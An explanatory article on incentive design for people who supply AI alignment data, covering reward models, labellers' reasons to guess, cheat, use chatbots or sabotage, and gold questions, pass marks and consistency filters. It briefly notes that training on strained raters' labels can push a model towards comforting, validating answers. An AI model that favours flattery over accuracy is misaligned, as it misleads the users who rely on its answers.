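# Designing rewards for honest contributions to shared AI alignment datasets

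## Who contributes alignment data and what they gain by being dishonest

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Much of it relies on alignment datasets, which are collections of human judgments, or of attacks on a model, that developers use to train the model or test its behaviour. Contributors include contractors on hourly or per-task pay, ordinary users who click on the better of two chatbot answers, volunteers, and companies or hospitals that pool their data. Developers can rarely verify individual judgments after the fact, so the quality of a dataset depends a good deal on how much contributors gain by being honest compared with being dishonest.

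### What contributors supply

The simplest contribution is a preference comparison, in which the contributor sees a prompt and two answers and reports which answer is better. Red-teaming takes more invention because the contributor has to write a prompt meant to make the model misbehave, for instance by giving instructions for a crime, and submits it with the failure it caused. For ratings and written feedback, the contributor gives a score and usually reasons for it.

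Commercial projects often combine these tasks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT users' prompts for OpenAI. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of generated answers. Their instruction guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", but there is no answer key for appropriate warmth.

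Comparisons also come from users who were not hired as annotators. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two answers and asks them to choose one. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. But they have no reward for judging carefully and no obligation to do so.

### How comparisons become a reward model

A pile of comparisons does not tell a developer how good a new answer is. The usual remedy, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out step by step, is to fit a reward model: a model that gives every answer a numerical score, chosen so that the scores account for the comparisons. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers a and b have scores r_a and r_b, then

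P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.73, and a lead of two points raises it to 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. To fit the model, the developer looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(winner beats loser) over the dataset. The developer then trains the AI system to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but fits the same formula to the same comparisons, so it doesn't protect against bad comparisons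 either.

Random labels shrink the gap between fitted scores and can reverse their order. Suppose careful readers prefer a to b 80% of the time. The fitted gap between the two scores is then log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If half of the labels come from contributors who choose at random, a wins only 65% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.62. With many labels, a still scores higher than b, but a clear difference looks slight. The order may be wrong if each pair has only one or two labels.

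### Why contributors misreport

Saving effort is probably the most common motive, and working conditions strengthen it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a US trade union, found a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of the workers with a time target for each task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't trained for. The sample is small, and the union has an interest in such findings. Still, a worker who doesn't have time to read both answers can guess which is better, and no one can detect the guess from a single click.

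A newer way for contributors to save effort is to ask a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand people. The rules forbid contractors to use AI. Two said people had lost their jobs for it, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". A contractor who admitted using AI, and showed what was presented as a termination letter, spoke of needing "a little boost".

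Reviewers meant to catch AI-written work have little evidence to use. Their instructions prohibit GPTZero and other AI detectors as unreliable, and also prohibit telling suspected contributors what raised suspicion. Reviewers look for repeated words, telltale punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern.

Anonymous interviews cannot show how common the practice is. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from online crowds. Of those 100, 44 had seen chatbot-written responses. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. These figures concern written text. Chatbot use should be even harder to detect in preference comparisons, where there is no writing style to inspect.

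When an annotator uses a chatbot's answer, the developer gets a model's judgment instead of the human one they wanted, even if the answer is sensible. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a chatbot's suggested labels. The suggestions did not make them faster, but did make them more confident and pulled their labels towards the chatbot's. Nobody cheated, since the researchers supplied the suggestions, but the pull would presumably be no weaker on someone who secretly consults a chatbot to finish sooner. Whether a chatbot-assisted label is dishonest depends on what the developer asked for, and not every project bans chatbots. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a suite of reward models, let the annotators of its preference data consult search engines and leading chatbots under detailed guidelines.

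Other contributors do some or all of the work but claim more pay than they are due. When pay depends on volume, a red-teamer can submit one attack in twenty slightly different wordings, and a labeller can copy a friend's answers or open a second account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a trade in accounts on Outlier, a training-data platform owned by Scale AI. Because the platform pays by location, workers in low-wage countries buy or rent accounts registered in richer countries and split the earnings with the nominal owner. One organiser in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

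Some of the reporters' sources were swindlers, one of whom took $100 from them and delivered nothing. A rented account does not necessarily mean bad labels, and one worker maintained that good work keeps an account active. Rented accounts are a problem for payment rules because many rules compare one contributor's reports with another's and assume that two accounts are two people.

Weak checks also let junk through. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* reports on an *Inc.* magazine investigation of a Scale AI project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said that contributors submitted gibberish and chatbot-written reasoning and were often paid for it. Some contributors the company had removed came back by disguising their location. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had removed spam before any data reached customers.

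A company can free-ride without reporting anything false. In a group of ten companies that pool red-teaming data, each contribution might cost its owner 100 and make the shared dataset worth 30 more to every member, including the owner. The group gains 300 for each 100 spent, but the contributor loses a net 70, and a company that contributes nothing still benefits from everyone else's data. If the rules require some contribution, the cheapest response is to send filler.

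Contributors may have reasons other than money to be dishonest. One who wants the finished model to favour a political view, a product or just a style of answer can use the labels to steer it. Suppose a developer averages ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. Nine contributors rate an answer 5, and the tenth thinks it deserves 6. Reporting 6 brings the average to 5.1, while reporting 10 brings it to 5.5, which is closer to the rating the tenth contributor believes is right. Even a contributor who cares only about the quality of the model therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

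Reward models encourage the same behaviour because they also merge many people's judgments into a single score. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned voting and payment rules, An and Du (2026) describe the standard training method as a hidden election. When labellers differ, it ranks answers roughly as a Borda count would, by their average position in everyone's ranking. Contributors who understand this can influence the result through the labels they give and the comparisons they choose to supply. Rawat likewise warns of strategic and ideologically motivated labellers, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points to separate research on people who manipulate pairwise labels. This work is largely theoretical, and while it establishes that the incentive exists, it provides much less evidence about how many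 contributors act on it.

The only first-hand account of sabotage comes from a contractor who had trained models for various AI companies and told Cox of either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, in order to damage the models. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. Per label, a saboteur does more harm than someone who guesses. In the earlier example, careful readers prefer answer a 80% of the time. If a tenth of the labellers guess, a's share of the wins falls to 77%. If that tenth instead reads carefully and reports the opposite, it falls to 74%. One saboteur therefore does as much damage as two guessers, but has to read the answers properly to do it.

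### Why the developer cannot simply check

Developers often can't simply pay contributors of alignment data for right answers, because the right answer is unclear even to experts. In a first inspection of its pool of comparisons, *Skywork-Reward-V2* found many pairs with extremely ambiguous preference signals, and it gave priority to the more objective, less controversial ones. That makes checking easier, but it leaves out many of the questions on which a developer most needs human judgment.

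Expert review is expensive, and Cai and Li consider it impractical at scale for user feedback because every prompt and pair of answers is new and someone would have to read each one. Gold questions, which are items with a known answer hidden among the ordinary ones, don't suit user feedback either, since the platform does not choose what its users ask. Companies can watch contractors more closely than users. According to Futurism, Mercor, which recruits contractors for OpenAI and others, makes them install time-tracking software. Such software records hours at the keyboard but not whether anybody thought about the answers, and Mercor's spokeswoman said the company had still caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs.

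The last option is to wait and see how well the trained model performs, but a single contributor's effect is too small to detect in practice. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 200 of them from one person. If that person guesses, and a careful reader would be right 80% of the time, about 60 more labels will be wrong, or 0.06% of the dataset. Suppose the model's success rate on a test then drops by the same 0.06 percentage points. A test on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and reducing that to half the size of the effect would take nearly three million prompts. The contributor may also have been paid and left before the developer has a trained model to test.

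### The labelling example and the terms for analysing it

In a simple example, a labeller must say which of two answers is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one before anyone reads them. Careful reading costs the labeller 20 cents in time and attention, which is what 48 seconds of work earns at the union survey's median wage. It finds the better answer with probability 0.8. Guessing costs nothing and is right half the time. Different readers make their mistakes independently.

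Suppose the developer pays a flat 30 cents per comparison. The careful reader keeps 10 cents and the guesser keeps 30. Doubling the fee leaves them with 40 and 60, so the guesser is still 20 cents ahead, as at any flat fee. To make reading worthwhile for someone who cares only about money, the payment must depend on the report in a way that lets a reader expect to be paid at least 20 cents more than a guesser.

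The flat fee is a mechanism, the full set of rules that turns reports into payments, credit or a trained model. An and Du note that mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules, is often called "inverse game theory". A game theorist takes the rules as given and predicts what self-interested people will do, whereas a mechanism designer starts from the desired behaviour and looks for rules that would produce it.

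Game theorists call a situation an equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. In a truthful equilibrium, honest reporting is each contributor's best choice as long as the others also report honestly. Suppose a developer pays two labellers a bonus whenever they agree. If one reads carefully, the other is more likely to agree by reading too, and a large enough bonus makes the effort worthwhile. But if one always picks the answer on the left, the other does best to do the same without reading. This rule can therefore have both an honest equilibrium and one in which neither labeller reads anything.

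In a strategyproof mechanism, honesty is a best choice for each participant whatever the others report. Theorists measure how far a rule falls short of this by its regret, which is the most a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A strategyproof mechanism has zero regret for every participant and every combination of reports. The usual definition assumes that people already know their own opinion. A labeller has to spend 20 cents to form one, so the rules must make it worthwhile both to read and to report what the reading revealed. People who want to steer the model need no added incentive to read.

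Any mechanism must also satisfy a participation constraint and stay within the developer's budget. The participation constraint requires that honest contributors expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away. In the example, that means an average payment of at least 20 cents per comparison, or more if better-paid work is available. The constraint also rules out schemes that enforce honesty with fines so heavy that careful people refuse the job. At 30 cents each, 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, and having three labellers judge every item raises the cost to $9,000. The majority of three careful readers is right about 90% of the time, against 80% for a single careful reader. If one of the three guesses, the majority is right exactly 80% of the time, so the extra $6,000 does not improve accuracy.

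## Deciding what an honest report is

The labelling example assumes that one of the two answers is better and that a careful reader can usually tell which. For a lot of alignment data, there is no such fact. Suppose a chatbot quotes a swear word from a song, and the developer asks a contributor about the answer. Her honest response depends on the question. She might say that the answer doesn't offend her, that it breaks the developer's written policy because the policy bans the word, or that 60% of people in her country would take offence.

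Before choosing a payment rule, a developer has to decide whether contributors should report a personal preference, a judgment under guidelines, or a forecast of what others would say. If she only asks "Is this offensive?", she won't know which of these a contributor has given. An honest report answers the question she asked and matches the contributor's signal, meaning what the contributor privately learned or felt after examining the item.

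### What the developer wants the judgments for

The choice depends on why the developer is consulting people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on human comparisons through a reward model). He calls them extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when choosing labellers. An honest report here is the annotator's best judgment of what the designers would say, even if she thinks the designers are wrong.

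When annotators provide evidence, they tell the designers something new. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or what a community believes. When annotators have authority, they decide the matter, much as a legislature does, and their reports count because of who they are. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only as a random or representative group, and only if the developer agrees to be bound to some degree by what they decide.

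Coyne doesn't discuss pay, but he does say which checks suit each role. A developer can't fairly base pay on a check that doesn't suit the report. Gold questions answered by the designers suit extension. Agreement between annotators suits both extension and questions of fact, since honest people should converge on an answer to either. For questions of fact, gold answers from a reliable outside source should also work. Coyne advises against both checks where annotators represent a population's preferences or exercise authority. These annotators may differ for good reasons, and a bonus for matching the staff or the majority would reward them for hiding their differences.

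A developer who wants evidence about a community must also choose between asking for personal views and asking for forecasts. If it wants personal views, it can recruit a representative group and should pay every member the same, because nobody's answer is wrong. If it wants forecasts, it can recruit people who are good at judging what the community thinks. A forecast of, say, 60% agreement can be right or wrong, so the developer can poll a random sample of the community later and pay more for closer forecasts.

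Mixing the roles in one project causes problems. Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, because selecting people for agreement with the designers destroys the independence that gives them authority. Vague instructions also mix the roles, though less obviously. InstructGPT's labellers had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Two honest labellers could interpret this differently and disagree, and both would then lose any bonus paid for agreement.

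### Dishonesty, error and real disagreement

A contributor is dishonest if she reports something other than her signal, or reports as if she had examined an item when she hasn't. She is mistaken if she faithfully reports a signal that is wrong. Two contributors really disagree if both report faithfully and no fact, policy or poll would show either to be mistaken. The rater in the previous section who believed an answer deserved 6 and reported 10 was dishonest, even though a colleague could sincerely have given it a 10.

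Payment can discourage dishonesty, and it can reduce errors by making careful reading worthwhile, but it should not influence real disagreement. Dishonesty, error and disagreement can all produce the same label. In the labelling example, if one contributor in ten guesses, then out of every 100 labels the guessers get 5 wrong and the careful readers get 18 wrong, so nearly four in five wrong labels come from honest people.

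Watching how people work helps only a little. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of answers before choosing. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers at least twice, which suggests they found the choice hard. Docking pay for disagreement would therefore penalise some of the people who had thought most about the choice.

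### When there is no opinion to report

Sometimes a contributor reads an item carefully and still has no view of it. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) applies a finding from survey research to alignment data. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost uncorrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People with no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

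Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one annotator had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, including a case where one annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. For instance, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of the other five cases, four looked like confusion about the task and one like a real but unsettled view.

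The researchers based these labels on their own sense of which content could support a preference. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 25 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

The wording of a prompt can also change a person's rating. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100, according to their own values. Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version. Inattention is unlikely to explain these differences, because the dataset excluded people who failed attention checks and the rest rated clear-cut prompts sensibly.

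A payment rule cannot elicit an opinion that the contributor doesn't have. The rule makes her expected pay highest when she reports her signal, and without a signal she can only look for the answer that pays best. If she gets a bonus for matching other people, she will guess the popular answer. If the bonus is for repeating her own earlier ratings, a method the next section covers, she will give every greeting a 50. Her data then looks reliable but contains no preference. Higher pay may lead her to think for longer, which can produce a view on a hard question but is unlikely to produce one on "Hi there!"

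Asking for reasons doesn't settle the matter either, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the writer held the view before being asked. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 people that secretly swapped the chosen answer for the rejected one in 200 trials and had participants justify "their" choice. Some defended the answer they had turned down. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice without reporting anything wrong, so some trace of a preference survived. Even participants who could describe the swap afterwards had missed it in most of their own swapped trials.

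The practical remedy is to drop content that nobody could have a view on and to let contributors answer "unsure". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend not penalising that answer, but under a flat fee, lazy contributors can use it to get paid for doing nothing. Where right answers exist, the developer can pay more for "unsure" than a guess would earn on average, but less than reading would earn after accounting for effort. Suppose a correct label in the labelling example pays $1. A reader expects 80 cents, or 60 after subtracting the effort of reading, and a guesser expects 50. If "unsure" pays 55 cents, reading is still the best choice, but anyone who would otherwise guess does better to answer "unsure".

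### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how the PluriHarms data would change if they removed annotators whose ratings may contain no preference. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided that by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 counted as consistent, while a ratio near 1 meant that the person's ratings within a theme were about as scattered as a random selection.

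Next they split the annotators at the median for consistency, repeatedly drew panels of five, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority harm labels, but that figure seems to combine both counts (28 of 150 prompts). Removing the less consistent half flipped only 17 labels, or about 11%.

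The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Since the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, which is still a large shift towards stricter judgments.

The stricter judgments aren't necessarily better. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild, borderline and dangerous prompts. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a safety question to a request for instructions. An annotator who rates them all 90 looks perfectly consistent because her ratings don't vary. Another who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks erratic, and the ratio can't distinguish her from someone answering at random, even though she may be the only one of the two who considered more than the topic.

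Such a filter may also remove legitimate minority views. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, so at least some permissive ratings probably reflect what people believe. However, the traits they measured explained only about 2% of the variation on their own.

Ghafouri and colleagues have a partial answer. Someone who consistently holds an unusual view should pass a consistency test, and they found that demographic and political traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. They also accept that strict thresholds can discard valid data, advise human review before excluding anyone, and leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. But people can sincerely hold a minority view without having worked it out in detail, and a consistency test would exclude such people first.

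Filters based on agreement with others are riskier for dissenters. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets, one of them about AI safety, in which the spammers were known. The filters often removed people who disagreed and kept the spammers. Once they removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, and a spammer who always picks the most common answer still agrees with other people fairly often. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) adds that projects reach high agreement scores by removing annotators or labels that diverge, then mistake that agreement for quality.

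A better approach is to screen for effort. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes the Community Alignment dataset, reports the removal of more than 350 annotators who had repeatedly failed quality checks. Annotators gave written reasons for 28% of their choices, and the checks included attention tests and a review of those reasons for copied text and suspected AI use. Written reasons show whether an annotator did the work, although the swapping experiment suggests they can't prove that a preference was real.

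### Strain that shifts honest judgments

A contributor's signal may also depend on the state she is in. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain, for example after hours of distressing prompts, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. These raters would be honestly reporting preferences that their working conditions had changed.

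If a fraction f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing one answer by δ, the overall probability of that choice rises by f × δ. With a fifth of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels won't average this bias away. Training can also enlarge it, because the trained model's odds of giving the favoured answer over the other grow by a factor of exp(Δr/λ), where Δr is the change in the gap between the two reward scores (about 0.12 here) and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple.

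So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The numbers are illustrative, and most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderation, a related but different job. The proposed pilot would compare answers from three versions of one open model on 200 prompts to check whether the measures of emotional style work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it couldn't show that raters' strain caused any difference. A direct test needs either companies' records of what each rater saw and when, or a controlled experiment.

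The idea still matters for payment, because the judgments of raters who work the same shift on the same material may drift in the same direction. They would still agree with each other and so keep earning any bonus for agreement. Breaks, limits on distressing material and pay that doesn't reward speed are sensible precautions whether or not the effect is proven.

### Matching the report to the payment

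The designer can start by asking whether anything outside the contributor's mind could show a report to be wrong. If a fact could show this, the task is factual. If only the developer's policy could, contributors should judge under written guidelines. If a survey of other people could, contributors should forecast its result. If nothing could, the developer is asking for a personal preference and should pay for participation and effort, whatever the answer. The examples below largely follow Coyne's recommendations, and the payment columns extend his advice on checks.

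| Report | Suitable task | Payment that fits | Payment to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Gold questions, peer prediction, measured contribution to the model | Flat pay without checks |
| Judgment under guidelines | Does this tone follow the style guide? | Gold questions answered by the developer, peer prediction, measured contribution | Flat pay without checks |
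| Forecast | What share of users would find this offensive? | Closeness to a later poll | Matching the staff's own opinion |
| Personal preference | Should the chatbot take a side in this political dispute? | Equal pay with effort checks, plus training rules that limit steering | Gold questions, bonuses for agreement |

Peer prediction pays people based on a statistical relation between their reports. That relation need not be simple agreement, so some versions may tolerate differences in taste. Rewards based on measured contribution, as in data Shapley, require a test of how good the model is. If the developer's staff write the answers to that test, contributors are paid to extend the staff's views, even if the recruitment notice asked for the contributors' own.

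Many real tasks belong in several rows. The question "Which answer is more helpful?" mixes correctness with tone and length. Coyne recommends splitting such questions up and applying separate rules to each part, so that a contributor could earn a bonus for spotting a wrong dose and a flat fee for saying which tone she prefers. The developer must then decide how much each part counts in training, and Coyne points out that this too is a question for the designers, the evidence or a representative group to settle.

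## Paying against known answers and repeated questions

When a task has right answers, or a written policy that determines them, the developer can tie pay to accuracy. Checking every label would cost too much, so developers usually hide gold questions, whose answers they already know, among the ordinary items. Contributors can't tell which items affect their pay, so they have a reason to answer all of them carefully.

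*All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes the default settings of CrowdFlower, then a popular crowdsourcing platform. New workers took a quiz of ten gold questions, which are questions with known answers. After that, each page of ten items included one gold question, and workers had to keep their accuracy on gold questions at 70% or above to count as trusted. The penalty for careless work was losing the job. A developer can also attach money to each gold question and calculate how much is enough to discourage careless work.

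### How large the bonus must be

In the labelling example, careful reading costs 20 cents and raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose 10% of the items are gold, and the developer pays a bonus of B for each gold question a labeller gets right. Any given item has one chance in ten of being gold, so reading is worthwhile if

0.1 × B × (0.8 − 0.5) ≥ $0.20,

so B must be at least $6.67. If only 5% of the items were gold, it would have to be $13.33.

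At $6.67, this bonus pays a careful reader 53 cents per comparison on average, but it also pays a guesser 33 cents for luck. The developer can avoid most of that expense by paying only for correct answers beyond the number a guesser would expect to get. Suppose a labeller does 1,000 comparisons, 100 of them gold, and earns $8 for each correct gold answer after the fiftieth. A careful reader gets about 80 right and earns $240, which leaves $40 after $200 worth of effort. A guesser gets about 50 right and earns about $16 on average, because she sometimes gets more than 50. The developer now pays a careful reader 24 cents per comparison, less than the 30-cent flat fee, which gave labellers no reason to read.

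The rule needs plenty of gold questions, though. If the job has only 100 comparisons, with 10 gold questions and $8 for each correct gold answer after the fifth, a labeller who reads the comparisons is left with about $4, while one who guesses makes about $5.

Gold questions also cost money without adding labels to the dataset. Someone has to establish the answers, and the developer then pays contributors to answer the same questions.

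### Pass marks and proportional bonuses

Companies often prefer a simpler scheme, with base pay for everyone and a single bonus for those who pass a quality check. Two related papers examine what companies lose by using it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, since revised) models the choice facing someone who labels preference comparisons. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the result on pass marks to other kinds of annotation, such as written answers, and tests gold questions on real people.

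Both use a principal-agent model, the standard economic description of an employer (the principal) who can't observe how hard a worker (the agent) is trying. In the version for comparisons, the annotator picks a quality level η, which is the share of items she labels carefully, and she flips a coin on the rest. Higher quality takes more effort, and the last improvements may take the most. The company sees only n checked items and must base her pay on those. Liu and colleagues compare its profit with what it would make in the first-best, the best outcome possible if it could observe η directly.

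Imperfect checks cost the company money because the model assumes that annotators dislike risk. Even a careful annotator can have an unlucky run of checks, so she wants higher average pay to compensate for that risk. If she cared only about her average pay, a suitable proportional bonus would achieve the first-best outcome however few items the company checked.

With a pass-or-fail bonus, which economists call a binary contract, the company's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) as the number of checks, n, grows. With a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the average result, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *How Humans Help LLMs* also proves that no contract can do better than the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by a little over half with a pass-or-fail bonus and by three quarters with a linear contract.

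The pass mark does worse because annotators reduce their effort towards the minimum needed to pass. Suppose the labeller with 1,000 comparisons and 100 gold questions gets a $300 bonus if she answers at least 70 of the gold questions correctly.

| Share of comparisons she reads | Chance of the bonus | Average bonus minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | $98 |
| 90% | 96% | $108 |
| 80% | 85% | $94 |

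If she reads everything, she is almost certain to pass, so guessing on a tenth of the comparisons saves her $20 of effort and lowers her expected bonus by only about $10. Guessing on a second tenth would cost her more than it saves. But under the $8 rule, each extra comparison she reads adds 24 cents to her expected pay, whether she already reads 70% of them or 95%.

More checks make any given quality above the pass mark safer, so the labeller relaxes and moves closer to the mark. In the model, with n checks, her quality settles above the mark by an amount of order √(log n / n). Her chance of failing is then of order 1/√(n log n), whereas it would have fallen exponentially if she had kept her quality fixed. An earlier economic result by Frick and colleagues, which favoured pass marks, assumed that workers could choose only between a few separate quality levels, such as reading everything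 or reading nothing. Real labellers can also make small cuts, such as skipping a tenth of the reading.

Raising the mark is only a partial remedy because it also fails honest people. At a mark of 78, someone who reads every comparison still misses the bonus about a quarter of the time. Pass marks do have an advantage over linear bonuses. Liu and colleagues point out that a pass mark lets the company predict the quality an annotator will choose, since she will end up near it, while a linear bonus doesn't guarantee this. But a developer with only a few dozen checks per person should probably start with a linear bonus.

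### Choosing the gold questions

The model's results apply only if gold questions have certain answers and look like the ordinary items. If the answers are uncertain, the developer will fine people for reasonable disagreement. If the questions stand out, annotators will make an effort only on the checks. Liu and colleagues propose finding suitable questions with an existing reward model, which estimates the probability that one answer beats the other. The developer picks the pairs with probabilities closest to 0 or 1.

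To see whether those pairs had clear answers, they compared a reward model from the Skywork series with the labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the model agreed with more than 90% of the labels on the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern. One of the six datasets, UltraFeedback, takes its labels from GPT-4, so agreement there is little evidence of what people prefer. A gold set with even 5% wrong answers would repeatedly penalise the best annotators, so it makes sense to have experts review the candidates, as the paper suggests.

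Liu and colleagues then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each chose the safer of two answers to nine prompts, two of which were gold. Half saw ordinary-looking gold questions on which a reward model's confidence was above 99.99%. The other half saw the same two prompts with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold questions right.

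Participants who passed the ordinary-looking gold questions got 92.2% of the other seven items right, and those who failed got 81.1%, a gap of about 11 points. For the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7 points. The ordinary-looking questions therefore separated good annotators from weaker ones more clearly, which fits the theory. But with 45 people in each half and seven scored answers per person, chance could produce a difference of this size.

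The experiment tested whether gold questions identify good annotators. It doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder, because both halves could earn it and nobody worked for flat pay. On the effect of pay, the paper cites an older study by Christopher Harris, which found that rewards based on gold questions improved workers' accuracy on human-resources tasks.

The most certain pairs look like the rest of the dataset, but they are its easiest items, so choosing them lets a labeller do well on gold questions without the effort that other items need. Suppose skimming an item takes 5 cents' worth of effort and reading it carefully takes 20 cents' worth. A skimmer gets 95% of easy gold questions right and a careful reader gets 97%, while on the hard items the skimmer does little better than guessing. With one gold question in ten, the bonus would have to reach $75 before that two-point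 difference made careful reading pay better than skimming. The Prolific experiment doesn't test this, because its seven ordinary items also had fairly clear answers.

Easy gold questions are also poor at catching labellers who paste every item into a chatbot. If a reward model is almost certain which answer is better, a chatbot will probably choose the same one. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which deals with annotators who may rely on AI, gives each item sent to a human the same fixed chance of being a check, so some checks fall on items that the AI gets wrong. Those checks take a lot of work to set up, because someone has to find the right answer to a question that a good model gets wrong.

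### Expert review and asking twice

A developer without gold questions can have an expert relabel a random sample of each annotator's finished work. Such spot checks need no prepared answers and cover hard items as well as easy ones. However, a careful annotator and an expert may well disagree about a close call. In the model, the probability that they agree on a checked item is

(1 + c̄η) / 2,

where c̄ measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean the same way, averaged over the dataset. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if agreement is no more likely than a coin toss.

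In the labelling example, if the expert is also right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes, a careful reader agrees with the expert on 68% of items and a guesser on 50%. That makes c̄ 0.36. The smaller gap also raises the bonus needed to make reading worthwhile. With spot checks on a tenth of the items, the developer would have to pay $11.11 for each agreement, compared with $6.67 for a gold question with a certain answer.

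Liu and colleagues estimated how many checks it takes to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful on, say, 80% or 90% of items. On three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test needed roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator to bring errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth dataset, from Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week, experts would have to relabel a few hundred of those items, so the company might as well hire the experts to do the labeling.

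Their alternative is self-consistency monitoring, in which the annotator labels some items twice without being told and the company counts how often her two labels match. If δ/2 is the probability that a careful annotator contradicts herself, the probability of a match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

This has the same form as the formula for expert review, with 1 − δ in place of c̄. Repeated questions therefore need fewer checks when 1 − δ is larger than c̄, that is, when careful people agree with themselves more reliably than with the expert. If the careful reader contradicts herself on 10% of repeats, 1 − δ is 0.8. The company would then need about nine times as many expert checks as repeats to measure a quality level of about 0.9 with the same precision.

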